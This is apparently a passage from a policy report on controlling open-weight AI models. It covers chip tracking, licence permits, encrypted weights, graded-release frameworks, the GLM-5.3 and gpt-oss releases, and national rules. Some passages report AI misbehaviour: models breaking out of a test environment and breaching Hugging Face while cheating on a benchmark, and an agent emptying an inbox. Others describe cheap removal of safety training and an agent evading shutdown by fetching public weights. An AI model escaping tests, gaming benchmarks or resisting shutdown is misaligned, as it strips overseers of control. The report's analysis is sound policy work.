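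The Chip Security Act would require such checks for exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepts on-site audits and certifications by American companies. But auditors can be deceived. US prosecutors accuse Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of conspiring to smuggle servers to China in a scheme that used heat guns to swap serial numbers and dummy servers to fool auditors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Next Web (2026). A signed reply from the chip should be harder to fake than a serial number on a label.

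At least in public, the industry has questioned whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA didn't confirm Foster's account, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory suggests he was right.

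The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July it was one of three chip bills that senators intended to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same ones (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If the act passes as the committee approved it, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require the checks. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this is too slow and that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to prepare.

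None of this limits what public weights do. A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which model it runs or for whom.

### Chips that need permission to run

If a chip enforced a usage licence, a manufacturer or regulator would control whether it could work at all by issuing signed digital permits, each valid for perhaps a month or a set amount of computation. The chip would check each permit's signature against a key fixed in its hardware and measure how much computation it had done. When a permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another.

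Parts of this already exist. Many chips check a signature before they load their own control software, and Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers could unlock by buying a licence. A scheme for AI chips would also have to stop owners from resetting the counter or replacing the control software, which they would have a strong incentive to try.

American lawmakers have avoided requiring anything like this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause keeps the government from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid a manufacturer to build one, although the group presents it as a ban. NVIDIA has ruled out kill switches in its own chips,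 with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

A permit would also have to distinguish between uses to help much with agents. Withdrawing a permit that covered all computation would stop the deployer's other work too. If the permit covered only certain models, the chip would have to recognise them reliably, even after fine-tuning or compression had changed the numbers in their weights.

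### Encrypted weights

Encryption avoids the problem of recognising a model, because a chip can't run the model without the right key. A release might work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file, which anyone can download.
2. The deployer's chip produces a signed report showing that it is genuine, approved hardware running approved software.
3. The developer's server checks the report and sends back a decryption key that only that chip can use.
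4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where the owner of the machine can't read or copy them.
5. The key expires after a set time, and the developer can refuse to renew it.

The hardware for this largely exists and is called confidential computing. NVIDIA's location software relies on the same chip features, according to Reuters. Companies mostly use confidential computing to hide their data, or a private model, from whoever owns the machine. NVIDIA offers it mainly on data-centre chips, so a model released this way wouldn't run on an ordinary gaming card. The mechanisms listed in the draft Chip Security Act are for finding diverted chips, and none involves encrypting models.

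This kind of release would give developers back much of the control they lose by publishing weights. They could revoke access or require a filter or an update. But users couldn't inspect or freely alter the weights, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. It would be more like a hosted model that runs on the customer's premises.

The scheme also fails if one person extracts the decrypted weights and posts them, because everybody then has an ordinary open-weight model. It doesn't restrict models whose weights are already public, and those would remain the easier choice for anyone who disliked the restrictions. The scheme would make most sense for a developer that would otherwise keep its model closed.

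### Why computation is a poor measure of autonomy

Suppose the decorator's computer had a chip that recorded everything it computed. At 02:01 the model proposes the command that moves 40 files. OpenClaw runs the command at once in "full" mode but waits for the decorator's approval in "ask" mode. The chip has done the same calculations in both cases, because the Gateway applies the approval rule after the model has finished.

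The amount of computation is no better as a guide. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses about three billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Reading 20,000 tokens of instructions and history and writing a short command therefore takes about 120 trillion operations:

20,000 × 2 × 3 billion = 120 trillion

A top gaming card can do that in about a second at peak speed and in several seconds in practice. An agent can delete a folder after a few seconds of computing, while a harmless job such as summarising old invoices might take the card all night. An agent whose user approves every step can also use more computing power than an unattended one that mostly waits for email.

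Encrypted weights could come closer to controlling autonomy if the developer released the key only to machines running an approved harness with command approvals switched on. The harness usually runs on the computer's main processor, so that processor would need protected memory too. Even then, the model's answers have to leave the protected memory to be useful, so a deployer could bypass the approvals by passing the proposed commands to a second program that ran them immediately.

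Limits on computing power are better suited to controlling how many agents someone runs. One person running thousands of capable agents at once needs a great deal of hardware, and a cloud company would notice the order. A host could cap how many tokens an unidentified customer may use in a day, which would restrict a large fleet without affecting the decorator. The cap would reduce how much the agents could do, but they could still do all of it unsupervised.

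### How quickly home computers catch up

Every control on data centres also works only if capable models are too big to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run open models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on knowledge and reasoning tests, a combined index and a ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag behind closed models may be somewhat longer.

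That finding is more than a year old. In a newer forecast, from a talk that AI Engineer summarised, Ahmad Osman said a smaller, more efficient model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a card with 32 GB of memory by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. If Osman is right, that level of ability will take about two years to get from the leading companies to a gaming card, roughly twice the longest delay in Epoch's estimate.

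The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly. Osman calls the forecast conservative, and it is one person's judgement, while Epoch's estimate rests on tests that may overstate small models' abilities. The ability to do long unattended jobs, where open models lag most, will probably reach home computers later than the ability to answer exam questions. A reasonable guess is that a given ability reaches expensive home hardware one to two years after the best closed models have it.

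Controls on hosts and data centres can therefore delay home use of a particular ability, but they can't prevent it for long. The delay may still be useful. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a year's delay gives people time to repair the flaws it would find. The strongest models at any time will still need rented or very expensive machines, so hosts will keep some control over those.

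### Privacy, security and concentrated power

These controls take away some of the reasons people choose public weights. The benefits of open models that Tse and colleagues list include keeping sensitive data on the owner's premises and working where the internet is unreliable. If hosts had to inspect prompts to find dangerous agents, they would read customers' mail and files. A chip that had to renew a permit or a key online would be a problem for a clinic with a poor connection.

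Location checks intrude much less. CAIS Action Fund argues that they protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is reasonable for data-centre chips, whose location reveals little about any individual. The argument would be much weaker if a government extended the checks to gaming cards, which are usually in people's homes.

The security objection applies most strongly to chips that someone can switch off remotely. Someone who stole the signing keys could disable other people's machines or issue permits to anyone, and a fault at the company issuing the permits could stop thousands of unrelated businesses at once. Security teams that use open models on their own machines to respond to attacks would lose some of the independence that makes those models useful to them. A location check that can't disable anything carries less of this risk, although any added control software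 can have flaws.

Power is already concentrated among those who sell access to AI. Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs in finished products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company with an interest in open models, but the worry about concentration is fair. Large hosts can afford strict customer checks more easily than small ones can. Permits enforced by chips would give the same kind of power to NVIDIA and to the government that regulates it.

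In June, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A foreign company that depended on either model then had good reason to want weights it could run itself, on chips that nobody else could turn off.

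## Does the decision to release weights matter more than every later control?

The US government's order in June was able to cut everyone off from two of Anthropic's models because Anthropic alone held the weights. Once weights are public, no order to the developer can do that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic makes its money from closed models, but its opponents also accept that a release is hard to undo. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of public weights, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

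Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Delaying release therefore lets a company gather more evidence before making a choice it can't reverse. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's American testers finished their assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. If they had found something alarming, the weights would already have been public.

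Publishing weights also makes a model available to every kind of user at once, from casual users to skilled programmers and well-funded criminal groups. A company that hosts a model can start with a few vetted customers and add others as it learns what they do with it. Tse and colleagues conclude that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. Toh and Jain add that testing the original model is little guide to how its derivatives will behave. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200 of computing, and nobody has to test such a copy before using it.

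Finally, a developer that publishes weights loses its other powers over the copies people download. Controls on online services, hosts and chips make up for only part of that loss.

This is a strong argument that release is the most important decision a model developer makes, but it is weaker as a claim about autonomy. The decorator's tax records moved because of OpenClaw's defaults, and the same command would have run if a hosted model had generated it.

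### Three proposals for graded release

Developers have options between keeping a model closed and offering it as a public download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests.

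The report's main criticism is that every company currently sets its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. That same month DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which then did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but it shows that one company can publish roughly what another considers too risky. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any form of open release.

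Toh and Jain's model, from autumn 2026, takes the decision away from developers. A regulator or standards body would place each system in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Intended for | Who gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anyone |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Anyone at the lower end; identified users or nobody at the upper end |
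| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Nobody outside controlled access |

The body would rate the system separately on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

This is the only one of the three proposals that makes autonomy a separate test. Its scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority over outside actions, as the decorator's agent does. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its other abilities are modest.

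The same weights are at level 0 in a chat window and at level 3 in OpenClaw, which makes them difficult to rate. If the regulator assumed the most permissive harness, it would have to withhold nearly every model that works well as an agent. If it rated the model alone, the autonomy test would do little. Toh and Jain also put anything offered for autonomous operation in the top tier. That seems to include GLM-5.2, which Z.ai promotes for long-running jobs and has already published.

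Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer decides how to release a model by assigning it to a risk zone. It releases a "green" model in full, restricts or stages the release of a "yellow" one, and suspends the release of a "red" one. To choose the zone, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-funded attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning, and how well society could cope. Models that surpass the best closed ones get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while models well behind them get lighter checks.

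The framework is the easiest of these schemes to adopt because it doesn't require setting up a new regulator first. It also lets a company that gains from publishing decide whether publishing is safe.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release before the framework appeared. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.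 The framework, which Concordia later wrote with Z.ai, uses this release as its example of good practice.

Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. All of the gains came from further training on the same base model, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, Z.ai was in effect holding back the results of that extra training. A rival with enough money and skill could have tried similar training on the public model.

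Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing a joint American and British test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

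That result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits. Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, and GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox in a controlled test.

The two-week delay gave the chosen partners time to use the model to look for flaws before attackers had it. It is hard to tell whether the safety evaluation could have stopped the release, because Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and its model card gives no safety results. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

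### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

OpenAI did publish the results of its tests. In 2025 it delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for further safety work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it on biology, giving it a web browser to use, and on hacking contests in which it had to break into practice systems.

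The altered gpt-oss model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" risk level. In biology it was usually the best of the open-weight models tested, though often by a small margin. On a set of outside tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and reported that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

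OpenAI was measuring marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define this as how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with what people can already do using closed models or other technology. If an equally capable model is already public, the marginal risk of releasing another may be close to zero, even if both are dangerous.

The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave the rival open models no harmful training. With the same treatment, they might have matched gpt-oss, and its added risk would have looked even smaller. The weakness lies in what happens next, since each release becomes part of the baseline for later ones. Suppose every new model may exceed the best public one by 5% on some measure of dangerous ability. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the best public model is 63% more capable:

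1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. It would help if all developers ran comparable tests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting evaluations like OpenAI's.

### What release tests say about unattended work

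Both of these release decisions depended on biology or hacking risks, which is typical. Nearly all the safety policies that AI companies had published by April 2026 set triggers for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang's 2026 Tsinghua University thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested more widely before it published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested. The table compares what the developers have reported.

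| Release | Biology and hacking | Scheming or sabotage | Asking before irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, worst-case study | Both, after harmful fine-tuning | No | No |
| Inkling | Both, with and without refusals | Yes | No result reported |
| GLM-5.3, model card | Hacking ability only | No | No |

In its study, OpenAI considered one risk related to autonomy, that of a model improving itself or its successors. It left this risk out of the testing because gpt-oss was far from its "high" level and further training was unlikely to change that.

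Developers do test whether a model *can* work alone. OpenAI's hacking tests included simulated networks where the model had to chain many steps together. Z.ai's model card reports several benchmarks of long jobs, including one that lets the agent work for up to ten hours and 600 turns. But the card presents success on these only as an advantage, and doesn't show whether the model pauses before deleting something important.

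The test suggested earlier for GLM-5-Turbo, counting how often a model in OpenClaw asks for consent, could show this before release. A deployer could still tell the agent not to ask, even if the model did well, but harness maintainers could use a poor result to identify models that need stricter defaults.

### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks for lack of substantial evidence that open release worsens it. An incident in July 2026 gives that decision some support. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI's control of the weights didn't prevent this. In tests with OpenClaw, the failure rates of open and closed models also overlapped.

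However, a lack of evidence means less when hardly anyone can collect it. A company can study the logs of agents on its own machines, but if a self-hosted agent goes wrong on someone's home computer, there may be no report.

Public weights could also plausibly make it easier for an agent to keep running after someone tries to shut it down. An agent running on a hosted model stops when the host cuts it off, and it would have to steal the weights to continue elsewhere. An agent running on an open-weight model could download another copy, provided it could find a machine to run it on. This argument explains how such a failure might happen, but doesn't show that one has.

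The framework is also inconsistent on this point. It adopts "red lines" from an earlier framework, including some for loss of control, and developers who follow it must suspend a release that crosses one. They therefore have to watch for loss of control with little guidance on how public weights affect the danger. Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of control as a risk if future evidence supports it. Since nobody can reverse a release, it would be better to look for that evidence beforehand, with tests like Apollo's.

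The decision to publish weights matters much less for smaller failures, such as when an agent emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Someone close to the agent has to notice and stop it, no matter who hosts the model.

### Why many people want weights released

The argument from marginal risk is strongest when a model isn't far ahead of others. Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling that it had trained not to refuse, and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models gave. Withholding Inkling would have deprived legitimate users of it while barely hindering people who wanted to do harm, since they could already download a model at least as good for that purpose.

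AI Frontiers' commentary argues more broadly that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Its claim that experts disagreed about how much AI helped attackers was fair when it appeared in August 2025, but the evidence on hacking has become considerably stronger since then. Thinking Machines, which favours open weights, cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance.

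Open weights also help researchers make AI safer. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying public weights. Much of the research on filtering and tampering described earlier would have been impossible with only chat access to the models.

Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Whether defenders gain more than attackers is uncertain. Zhang points out that defenders have to guard against every attack while an attacker needs only one success, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least for now.

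The July letter emphasises competition. With public weights, a small company can build on an advanced model without training one or depending on a single supplier. The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Some of its supporters have an obvious interest. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model. By 3 August, though, more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI, Google and OpenClaw, but not Anthropic.

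The letter's request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall. But published weights may be impossible to withdraw by the time the first harm is demonstrated.

The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. The AI Frontiers commentary would, if necessary, accept a requirement that developers get an outside evaluation before releasing a leading model, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons. Thinking Machines wants to widen access in stages, from vetted users to monitored public access and then possibly to open weights. At one suggested stage, customers could fine-tune a model that the company still hosts, so the company could still cut off their access. The two sides still disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

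### Eight developers and one release

A developer may also think its own restraint is pointless because somebody else will publish a similar model anyway. Suppose eight developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and each holds back with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold back is only 43%:

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

So there is a 57% chance that the ability becomes public, even though every developer is fairly cautious. To raise the chance that all of them hold back to 90%, each would have to hold back with a probability of nearly 99%. One developer's decision has limited effect. If a single developer became certain to hold back, the chance that all of them do would rise only from 43% to 48%.

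Common rules change the result by making several developers more cautious at once or by tying their decisions together.

| Rule | Chance that all eight hold back |
|---|---|
| None; each holds back with probability 0.9 | 43% |
| A rule raises five developers to 0.99 | 69% |
| A rule raises seven developers to 0.99 | 84% |
| A rule raises all eight to 0.99 | 92% |
| All eight obey one shared verdict, which is to hold back with probability 0.9 | 90% |

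The shared verdict reduces risk because it leaves one chance of a mistaken release instead of eight, even though nobody is more cautious than before. But a wrong verdict affects everyone, whether it lets a dangerous model out or keeps a useful one from the public. The row with seven developers shows why a rule in only some countries is worth having but leaves a large gap. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish regardless of the rules, and expect their scheme only to make such releases rarer.

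In practice, developers influence each other's release decisions. Once one releases its weights, the next release adds less risk, so the others have less reason to wait. A developer that holds back can also lead others to do the same by publishing the test results that persuaded it.

The model also treats release as something that either happens or doesn't, which understates the value of delay. Suppose the eight developers face the same choice every three months, and each still withholds its weights with a probability of 0.9. The first release then comes after 1.8 rounds on average, or a little over five months. If a common rule raises the probability to 0.99, the average wait is about 13 rounds, or more than three years. The ability still becomes public eventually, but people have much longer to prepare.

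That time helps only if software makers repair their products and users install the repairs. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their defences before the model became public. The Firefox attacks show the limits of this approach, because GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had already written but users hadn't yet received. Thinking Machines argues that the stages need to move quickly because defenders without early access have to wait for the better model.

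Nobody seems to have used the waiting time similarly to prepare for unattended agents. Z.ai's early partners were security specialists. A developer could also give the model to harness maintainers for those two weeks, so they could see how it behaves with command approvals switched off and choose their defaults accordingly.

### How current rules treat open release

The EU's AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers of systemic-risk models should evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because published models are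 hard to monitor. Under the code, anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Those duties are harder to enforce against an anonymous Hugging Face account than against a company, which regulators can find.

The United States has moved towards testing AI models before release. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess the most advanced models before they come out, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). But the testing plan the White House showed companies in August left out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, adds that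 it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, that submission is voluntary, and that open-weight models could face review later if they make a breakthrough.

Exempting open models makes some sense while they trail closed ones by several months. But irreversibility is a reason to control open models more strictly, because a company can correct a closed model after release and can't correct an open one. The details of the exemption may also have changed. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered.

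An American law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the measures dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Newer guidance from TC260, a national standards committee, focuses more on open release. Tse and colleagues report that it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. Z.ai's delay of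 GLM-5.3 went further, because it affected when people could get the weights at all.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies they controlled. The requirement didn't cover published models running on other people's computers, which developers have no way to shut down. For those models, the important provision was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. California's later law, SB 53, instead requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks, and leaves the decision to publish to them.
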